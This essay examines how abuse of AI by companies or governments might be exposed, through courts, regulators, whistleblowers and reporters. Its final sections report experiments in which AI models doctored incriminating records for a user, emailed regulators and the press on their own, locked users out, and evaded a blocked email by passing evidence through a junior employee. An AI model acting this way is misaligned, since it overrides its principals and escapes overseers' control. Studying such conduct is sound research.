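Criminal defendants can obtain records of abuse they didn't know about, because prosecutors have to disclose certain evidence to them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *We FOIA the ‘largest anti-left surveillance’ operation in US history* describes how Operation Keyhole, an ICE surveillance programme, came to light in the case of fifteen Minnesota organisers charged over efforts to disrupt the agency's work. *WIRED* reported on the programme, and the foundation then requested more records. An AI surveillance system could come to light in the same way if the government put one of the system's targets on trial.

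### Experts whom the company lets in

Experts invited by a company can see records that a court might take years to obtain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

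Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, but it redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, though it had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. That earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's internal risk report. The subjects differed, but the contrast also makes sense because an evaluator who sees more will see more that the company does not want its rivals to read.

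Anthropic has a serious reason for keeping some evidence confidential. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would accelerate the race that makes METR's finding worrying. METR could still state its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

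The drawback is that nobody else can check the reasoning. METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Such evidence benefits most from review by other experts, who might interpret it differently. Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control.

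METR's access still informed the public, which would otherwise have had only the more reassuring version of Anthropic's August report. In that public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

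In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that sharing it risked accelerating other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons not to publish the assessment did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence.

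Byrne has the stronger argument. The harm Anthropic describes would happen only if its rivals read the material. A committee might leak it, and its members would need technical help to interpret the data, but the company could let them read it in a supervised room with an expert adviser. White did not offer these terms in the letter.

### Committees and regulators

Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they have little power to punish a refusal. In 2018 one committee obtained internal Facebook documents because Ted Kramer, an American software executive who held them, happened to be visiting London. His company had acquired them through discovery in a Californian lawsuit. The committee ordered him to surrender them, although the Californian court had sealed them, and published them within weeks.

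The US Congress has stronger tools because its committees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so President Trump's opponents will chair those committees from January 2027. A committee could demand an AI contractor's logs or the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school, which members requested in July without success. It could also publish what it received. The Constitution protects members for what they do in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971.

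Companies usually negotiate over a congressional subpoena because they risk prosecution for contempt if they ignore it. Government departments face much less risk because the Justice Department, part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can sue instead, but that is slow. The House of Representatives sued in 2012 for records of a botched gun-trafficking investigation and settled in 2019.

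In the European Union, the AI Act gives regulators a right to see records but gives reporters no such right. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that do not cooperate. National authorities can examine the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks are not enough. They will have little to examine before December 2027, when the postponed duties for those systems begin. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, so a citizen might learn that a regulator had acted but not what it found.

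California, New York and Illinois have chosen a different approach, in which the largest AI developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027, at the same time as the Illinois law. California defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model. A minister who has opponents audited injures nobody and has the model under perfect control, so the developer would have nothing to report. The public cannot request the reports either, because California exempts them from its records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. (The Californian law also protects some whistleblowers.)

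British legislators seem to be considering something similar. Before an evidence session in October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for the companies, including whether they would accept mandatory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing. Those are things a model might do against its owner's wishes, so a rule limited to them would miss abuse by the owner.

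From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors may see records that nobody would volunteer, and the company cannot refuse the audit. But an auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework will notice political misuse only if the framework covers it.

### What only a leak would reach

Almost none of these routes work for the records of a security agency that uses AI against people abroad. Records laws exempt the agency, the EU AI Act does not apply to it, and its targets rarely learn enough to sue. Legislators on intelligence committees may see the files but generally cannot tell the public what is in them. The *Guardian* and its partners learned from leaked documents and insiders how Unit 8200 stored Palestinians' calls, and a lawful request would probably not have produced the same material.

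A chief executive who secretly had a model trained to serve him or her would be almost as safe. The public has no right to a private company's training records, and no victim would know to sue. The executive's own staff would write any incident report. An invited evaluator would depend on the company for the right files. An auditor might have to test the model to find the alteration, which is difficult when its makers are trying to hide it.

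The same goes for a few executives or officials who privately use a capability that outsiders don't know exists. A subpoena could reach them in principle, but a committee would have to know what to ask for. Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel showed how easily investigators miss something when nobody has told them where to look. In all these cases, the first outsider to learn of the abuse would almost certainly hear of it from somebody who worked there.

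## How well are insiders and reporters protected?

Insiders who report wrongdoing often suffer for it, at least in the cases that become well known. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers picked at random from two public lists, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation; the higher figure includes cases where the evidence was missing. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, at least four people received death threats, and roughly half suffered damage to their careers.

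At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Accused organisations often bring up the grudge, but it has no bearing on whether a document is genuine. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent made their last one to an outsider. Complaining internally before going to an outsider is dangerous for a source, because a manager who ignored the complaint may remember who made it when the story comes out.

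Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both leaked classified American documents, later lost it.

The sample is biased towards famous and successful cases, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Anonymous sources rarely become famous, so the 13 per cent figure for them is almost certainly too low. The retaliation rate may be too high, because a company that quietly fixes a problem and thanks the employee does not make the news. But the sample also omits everybody who stayed silent out of fear. Even among these whistleblowers, who did come forward, at least 43 per cent had feared retaliation and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act. The finding that whistleblowers gradually turn to outsiders is more reliable, since it matches a study without the bias towards famous cases.

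Beri and Baker want an office for AI whistleblowers that pays them a share of any fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of fines, though in the 2024 financial year it received almost 25,000 tips and rewarded 47 people. The idea suits cases where a company breaks safety rules, but it would work badly against an abusive government, which is unlikely to fine itself.

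### An engineer discovers profiles of journalists

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California is investigating a fault and notices that a federal agency uses the company's model to profile journalists. The profiles list whom each journalist meets and who their sources might be. None of the material is classified. The engineer's legal risk depends on whether they tell a manager, a regulator or a reporter.

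California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI insiders specifically, but it would do almost nothing for this engineer. The law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives this protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law's transparency rules or a danger from "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Profiling journalists involves none of these, and the law explicitly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

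*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who SB 53 protects. If a covered employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

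Proof of retaliation is usually very hard to find. The opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

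Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 leaves in place, would protect the engineer better. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, or to a manager with power to investigate it. The engineer could report a suspected breach of the federal Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including freedom of the press. The agency would surely rely on the act's exception for authorised law enforcement. But the engineer would be protected even if a court later agreed with the agency, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law.

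A separate federal law protects employees of government contractors who report an "abuse of authority" connected with a federal contract, even if it is not illegal. Under this law the engineer could go to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, to Congress, or to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The law does not cover work for intelligence agencies. Newsroom America listed a Senate bill to expand contractors' protections among the House's business for 30 November 2026.

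So, on paper, the engineer can tell a manager or a regulator with some confidence, but they might not act. The manager's company wants to keep the client. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and their successors know they could be dismissed too. A member of Congress from the opposing party would probably be more interested.

### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

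Most American whistleblower laws for private-sector employees protect reports about particular offences, such as securities fraud. These laws are poorly suited to AI because many of its dangers aren't illegal. The main federal proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would therefore also protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

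The law that protects federal employees has long used similar words, and one case shows how courts apply them. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that accidents had increased. Her department dismissed her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she returned to her job the following year. Judges consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A general complaint that the parks were unsafe would probably have failed, but Chambers gave the number of officers and reported a rise in accidents, which made her disclosure specific.

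Sayidali and colleagues apply the standard to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because there may have been no offence to report. Grassley's bill would protect the employee if they had reasonable grounds for the warning.

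The engineer's case is harder because profiling journalists threatens their freedom and perhaps their sources' jobs, but doesn't obviously threaten public health, safety or national security. The agency might even claim to be protecting national security. Senator Brian Schatz said in a statement republished by Capitol Releases that the bill also covers security failures and breaches of the law. The engineer would have to rely on the coverage of breaches of the law, as under California's existing statute. Even the most generous American proposal therefore focuses more on dangerous models than on customers who misuse them.

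None of this is law yet. Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors added, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues rate less highly.

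The amendment's prospects were still uncertain in early December. The House had passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). Only a committee had approved the Senate's version when Cooper and Burke compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) in October. On 3 December senators were still seeking additions to the year-end package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). No final text had settled whether the package would cover AI whistleblowers. If it does not, Grassley's own bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and somebody will have to reintroduce it.

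### Europe and the right to go public

The engineer would have broader rights in the European Union. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including data protection. They may report inside the organisation or go directly to an authority. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it did so for another reason. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

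The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for insiders' reports in November 2025. It accepts anonymous messages through an encrypted inbox, and the sender can return to read the reply. But the AI Office mainly supervises companies that make general-purpose models. An engineer who wanted to report a ministry for profiling journalists would usually have to go to a national authority, and data protection law might be easier to use than the AI Act.

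The directive's most unusual feature is that it can protect insiders who go to the press. It covers those who first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. It also covers those who go straight to the press if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or good reason to think that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. The collusion exception fits the engineer's case because the suspect is a government. But the directive does not apply to classified information, and it leaves national security to the member states.

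American private-sector employees have no comparable protection. Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial computer systems. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2011. The Act covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, and the court refused to add newspapers to that list. SB 53 and Grassley's bill have similar lists, and neither includes the press.

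Handing over documents also exposes the engineer to a trade secret lawsuit. A federal law of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected offence. That immunity does not cover disclosure to a reporter, so the company could sue the engineer for passing on a client's prompts even if the resulting article was entirely true. Leaking unclassified material to the press could be safer for an employee of the agency, because the law that protected Chambers covers federal employees who speak to reporters, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the material is classified.

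### When the evidence is classified

Suppose instead that the agency runs the model on a classified network and the engineer has a security clearance. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, including a reporter. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

The US Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. Leakers cannot defend themselves by showing that the leak exposed a crime or that the public gained far more than the country lost. When Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, stood trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them. The prosecutor objected, and the judge did not let Ellsberg answer. In Britain, the House of Lords likewise ruled in 2002 that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not argue that his disclosures served the public interest.

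An American executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking. But an engineer who leaks information because they believe it was classified for that reason still faces prosecution. The lawful routes for reporting it are an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress.

There are good reasons to restrict the release of military secrets, and a leaker may not know which detail would get somebody killed. But a public-interest defence would not have to excuse carelessness. A court could consider whether the leaker had tried a lawful route and how much they released beyond what was needed to expose the abuse. Under present law, an engineer who passes on one page about journalists commits the same kind of offence as somebody who publishes the names of undercover agents.

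### Silence by contract

Some AI employees have had to consider the financial cost of speaking out even where no secrecy law applied. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares under such terms, and the company dropped the terms after press coverage. The threat of losing shares could still have deterred people who signed without protest from speaking out.

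In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Senator Chuck Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about reports that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. California's SB 53 now bars AI developers from making contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A contract that prevents the same employee from talking to a newspaper may still be valid.

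In the autumn of 2026 two AI employees resigned and publicly criticised their companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded in a personal capacity. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

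Employees who resigned could criticise their employers by name, and public attention to AI risk rose sharply. But reporters can't check whether a company's culture is broken the way they can check a log. Someone who resigns also loses access to the records that might settle the argument.

### What the law allows reporters to do

American reporters who publish leaked material have much stronger legal protection than their sources. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. In 1993 an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. One of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Fredrick Vopper, a radio host, received the recording and broadcast it, and the officials sued him under the federal wiretap law.

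In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three because he had taken no part in the illegal recording, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast true information about a matter of public concern. The same reasoning would help a newspaper that received the engineer's documents, but not a reporter who had guessed the engineer's password or told the engineer how to break into the agency's server.

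The *Bartnicki* ruling is narrower than journalists sometimes suggest. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the call contained a threat of violence, which weakened the speakers' claim to privacy. Like the Pentagon Papers ruling, *Bartnicki* left open whether the government may prosecute a newspaper for publishing classified material. The Espionage Act is worded broadly enough to cover reporters, but the United States has never convicted a reporter at a traditional news organisation for publishing secrets. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. His plea bargain binds no other court, but it produced the first conviction of a publisher under the Act.

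Reporters who can legally publish a leak can still be ordered to name its source. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the First Amendment gives reporters no general right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Judith Miller of *The New York Times* spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to identify a source. Most states have laws that let reporters protect sources in state courts, but Congress has never passed a similar law for federal courts, where prosecutors bring leak cases.

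Reporters' protection in leak investigations depends heavily on the Justice Department's own rules, which an attorney general can change. Under President Biden, the department largely barred prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in these investigations. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that policy in April 2025. Under the rule that replaced it, prosecutors may again use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants, though they usually need approval from senior officials. They can also ask a phone company for a reporter's records, and the reporter may not find out until later.

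On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who had written about Trump's changes to the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops and a smartwatch. The Justice Department was investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, whom it charged that month with unlawfully keeping and passing on national defence information. Agents told Natanson that she was not the target. But she had collected more than a thousand contacts inside the government, most of whom had nothing to do with Perez-Lugones, and investigators could have identified many of them from her devices.

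The *Post* went to court, and Magistrate Judge William Porter stopped the government from examining the devices. In February he ruled that the court would search them instead of a Justice Department team. He also criticised prosecutors for failing to mention the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which restricts searches for reporters' material, when they asked for the warrant. The *Post* had asked for the devices back, but Porter did not simply order the government to return them.

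The ruling limited the damage in one case, but it came six weeks after the search, in which agents took a reporter's laptops. Sources who read about the search had reason to stop writing to reporters regardless of the ruling, and nobody can count how many did.

### How organisations trace a source

Investigators can often find a source without accessing a reporter's devices. They start with a list of people who could have seen the document and look for ways to narrow it. This becomes easier the more thoroughly an AI system logs its use. Logs that prove who asked the model to profile journalists may also show which engineer later opened that record.

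According to the FBI, Perez-Lugones took screenshots of a classified report, pasted them into a Word document and printed it. His employer's system recorded the printing and could retrieve a copy of the document. In Reality Winner's case in 2017, *The Intercept* showed a leaked NSA report to the government to check that it was real. Creases in the copy suggested that somebody had printed it and carried it out by hand. The agency's records listed six people who had printed the report. Of the six, only Winner had emailed *The Intercept* from her work computer, although about a different subject. She pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

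An organisation can also give each reader a slightly different copy. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending all its staff what looked like the same email. The copies differed in whether one or two spaces followed each sentence. Ten such gaps allow 2^10, or 1,024, versions, enough to give everyone in a company of a thousand a unique copy. Retyping the email removes this code, but it would not remove differences in wording, such as "large" in one copy and "big" in another.

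Many printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that records the machine's serial number and the time of printing. Researchers found such dots in the copy of Winner's document that *The Intercept* published, though the FBI did not cite them in its court papers.

Location data can reveal a meeting between a reporter and a source even if neither wrote anything down. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained the data of journalists who used the app. They had compared the journalists' internet addresses with those of staff to find out which of them might have met the journalists. The attempt failed to identify the leakers, and ByteDance dismissed the people responsible. A government could do the same with plate-reader records, which show whose car was parked near a reporter's home.

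AI makes this kind of search much easier. A language model can read every message that 20,000 employees send, which no security department could do, and it can compare a newspaper's account with the documents that each employee opened. The Dissenter's *Insider Threat* cited an April 2025 Reuters report that Elon Musk's government efficiency team, DOGE, had set up AI to look for "disloyal" federal employees. Reuters relied on two people familiar with the technology.

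Such monitoring would often flag the wrong person. If one of the 20,000 employees is the source and the software wrongly flags only one employee in a hundred, it will flag about 200 innocent people along with the source. A court would not convict anybody on that evidence, but an employer that only wants to frighten its staff may not mind the errors.

### What newsrooms can do

Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, a free system maintained by the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The source uses Tor, a browser that passes traffic through several computers so that no single one can link the user to what they are reading. The source gets a random codename and doesn't have to give a name or email address. When the source uploads a file, the server encrypts it so that only the newsroom's private key can open it. That key is kept on a computer that never connects to the internet, and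 a reporter carries the encrypted file to that computer to read it. The source can return with the codename to see any reply.

SecureDrop protects the delivery of documents, but if an engineer opened a restricted log at work and copied it to a memory stick, the employer may already have recorded both actions. Using Tor on an office network can attract attention too. A careful source therefore uses a personal device, away from work, and sends only documents that many other people could have opened. An encrypted messaging app such as Signal hides the content of a conversation and keeps very little data about it, but it can't protect messages on a phone that agents have already unlocked. Agents opened Natanson's work laptop with her fingerprint, but they initially failed to get into her iPhone because it was in Lockdown Mode, a high-security setting, according to a court filing reported by 404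 Media.

Newsrooms also make mistakes when they remove names from a document. In January 2018 *The Intercept* published minutes of a meeting at Britain's GCHQ, with a page cropped to hide the names of GCHQ and NSA staff. Cropping a PDF only changes which part of the page the viewer displays, so anyone could undo it with common software and read the names. *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026), on the website Libroot.org, described the error more than eight years later. Text under a black box can sometimes be recovered too. It is safer to delete the text, turn the page into an image and check the result by trying to recover what was there.

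The same post describes a subtler problem, which is that one outlet can reveal what another has redacted. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published an NSA interview with one passage blacked out. Six months later, a reporter from another outlet showed a version with the passage visible at a conference. This may not have been a mistake, since newsrooms can reasonably disagree about what to hide. But anyone with both copies can read whatever either outlet left visible, so outlets that share a leak need to agree on the redactions as well as the publication date.

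The surest way to avoid exposing a source through a document is not to publish the original. A newsroom can paraphrase it or retype short passages, and read a few lines to the accused organisation instead of sending a copy. It should still check whether the quoted words appear in every copy. But readers must then trust the newsroom's account, and outside experts have less to examine. The engineer's company could dismiss the story as an invention, and the newsroom might have to choose between leaving the accusation unanswered and publishing the page that identifies the engineer.

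As a compromise, ICIJ put a searchable database of companies and their owners from the Panama Papers online, along with selected documents, but never published the whole archive.

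## Who reports abuse when AI has replaced the staff?

Whistleblower laws help only if somebody inside the organisation knows about the abuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, think AI could leave nobody in that position. They point out that even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and other workers. This spreads power among many people, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a reporter. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person could, for example, develop new weapons without any staff who might blow the whistle.

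Some simple arithmetic shows how this would affect leaks. If n people know about an abuse and each has the same small chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows of an abuse has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent with 200 people and about 10 per cent with ten. A leader who replaced 190 of the 200 with AI would therefore remove most of the risk of being reported without automating everything. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't. The leader would also keep the ten most loyal people, so the real chance with ten would probably be below 10 per cent.

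### How well does the argument hold up?

Forethought assumes that AI will outdo top human experts in fields such as weapons development and public administration, that armies and governments will replace their employees with it, and that these systems will obey a leader who breaks the rules. It expects public scrutiny to push developers towards AI that follows the law, but describes how loyal systems could still come about. In one scenario, an army in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. In another, a company's AI engineers carry out any legal instruction because managers think stricter ethical limits would slow the work.

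AI has improved a great deal since Forethought published the argument in April 2025, but no government has come close to replacing its staff. Forethought expects automation to be gradual. In the meantime, people have to maintain the computers, update the models and manage the suppliers, and those people can leak. Documents from Microsoft, for example, helped to expose Unit 8200.

But people who run the machines may not know what the machines are doing. A technician who replaces a faulty disk learns nothing about the prompts on it. In the tax agency example, clerks would once have read the 400 returns, and one of them might have noticed how many belonged to opposition donors. When an AI agent reads the returns, the division head may be the only person at the agency who sees the whole list. The auditors who open the 60 cases each see only a few names.

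An instruction to an AI agent passes through a computer that may log it, whereas a minister can give a loyal subordinate an order in a corridor without leaving a record. But a reporter gets the log only if a person finds it and hands it over.

An AI system may also destroy evidence when its user asks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as the assistant of a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 altered company records that could incriminate him every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. The researchers had searched for scenarios that make models fail, so these rates don't show how often this would happen in real offices, and they didn't test human assistants for comparison. But an employee who doctors the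 accounts may regret it and testify years later, while a model usually retains nothing from a session unless somebody saves it.

### Should the most worried employees leave?

If only a few employees could witness an abuse, it matters who they are. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, has urged some of the most likely witnesses to leave. Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

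Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He wrote that the chief executives warn of catastrophe but behave as if they had no choice. He rejected the arguments that America must get there before China and that each company must get there before its rivals, and he did not expect governments to regulate in time. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, on colleagues who had accepted the race and kept their heads down. Bengio was partly recruiting, since he offered an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that stays under human control. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

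Bengio conceded that staff at the companies have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". He was writing about the loss of control over AI, not its misuse by executives, and he did not discuss what employees who left might have witnessed. Their departure could make a report of abuse much less likely. Suppose that 20 of 200 employees each have a 10 per cent chance of reporting an abuse and the other 180 each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 90 per cent. If the 20 leave, it falls to about 16 per cent.

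These numbers are invented, and a person who leaves may still act as a check. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move to METR, the group that evaluated the pace of Anthropic's research. Former insiders may know what an outside evaluator should ask for, though the company still decides what the evaluator sees. Employees who stay can also speak out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key employees who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning Coxon gave on resigning.

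Bengio's advice makes more sense for his own concern than for abuse of power. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous behaviour, but they are unlikely to discover that an executive has private access to a stronger one. Still, someone who stays to keep watch also helps build the technology, and may wait years without seeing anything to report.

### What AI systems did with evidence of wrongdoing

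If fewer people see an abuse, the AI systems doing the work might report it instead. In experiments, some models have done so without being asked.

In May 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's behaviour and risks released with it. Testers made the model an information assistant at a simulated drug company, with a system prompt that told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. While answering a simulated user's simple question, the model found files showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US drug regulator. Before the user could intervene, it emailed its findings to regulators and copied in the news organisation ProPublica. In other tests with similar prompts, the model locked users out of systems.

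The software developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives models similar documents and counts how often they contact outsiders. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that models given an email tool and the "act boldly" prompt contacted the government in 77.8 per cent of runs and the media in 18.9 per cent. That July, Browne's results for xAI's Grok 4 were 100 and 80 per cent, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*. When Willison tried the scenario himself, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote only to the fictional company's compliance officer and general counsel. He regarded the exercise as play-acting, because the prompt all but instructed the models to report and the documents described obvious crimes.

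Later tests confirmed that whether a model reports wrongdoing depends heavily on its prompt. In October 2025, Anthropic described experiments with Petri, its automated testing tool, which placed evidence of wrongdoing among a fictional organisation's files and gave the model a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting. Another model scored the attempts to report the wrongdoing from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25, but GPT-5 fell below 0.05 when the prompt no longer allowed it to act independently. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved or when the conduct was less serious.

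The models sometimes tried to report conduct that the test files presented as harmless, such as a company pouring clean water into the sea or adding sugar to sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. Models that make such mistakes can't be relied on to judge a complicated set of accounts.

Newer models leaked less often in a different scenario. Lynch and colleagues placed 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. No character suggested leaking. The models sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six models did so once, and six never did. The prompt included an instruction to do the right thing "even when it's hard", which is weaker than an instruction to act boldly, so the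 difference from the 2025 results may be due to the test as much as the models.

Counting direct leaks also misses subtler behaviour. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 took its concern to the company's leaders, who said they were going ahead. After a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive, the model tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a hesitant junior employee. It warned her about the risk to her job but also helped her write an innocent-looking question for researchers at other companies, which she posted.

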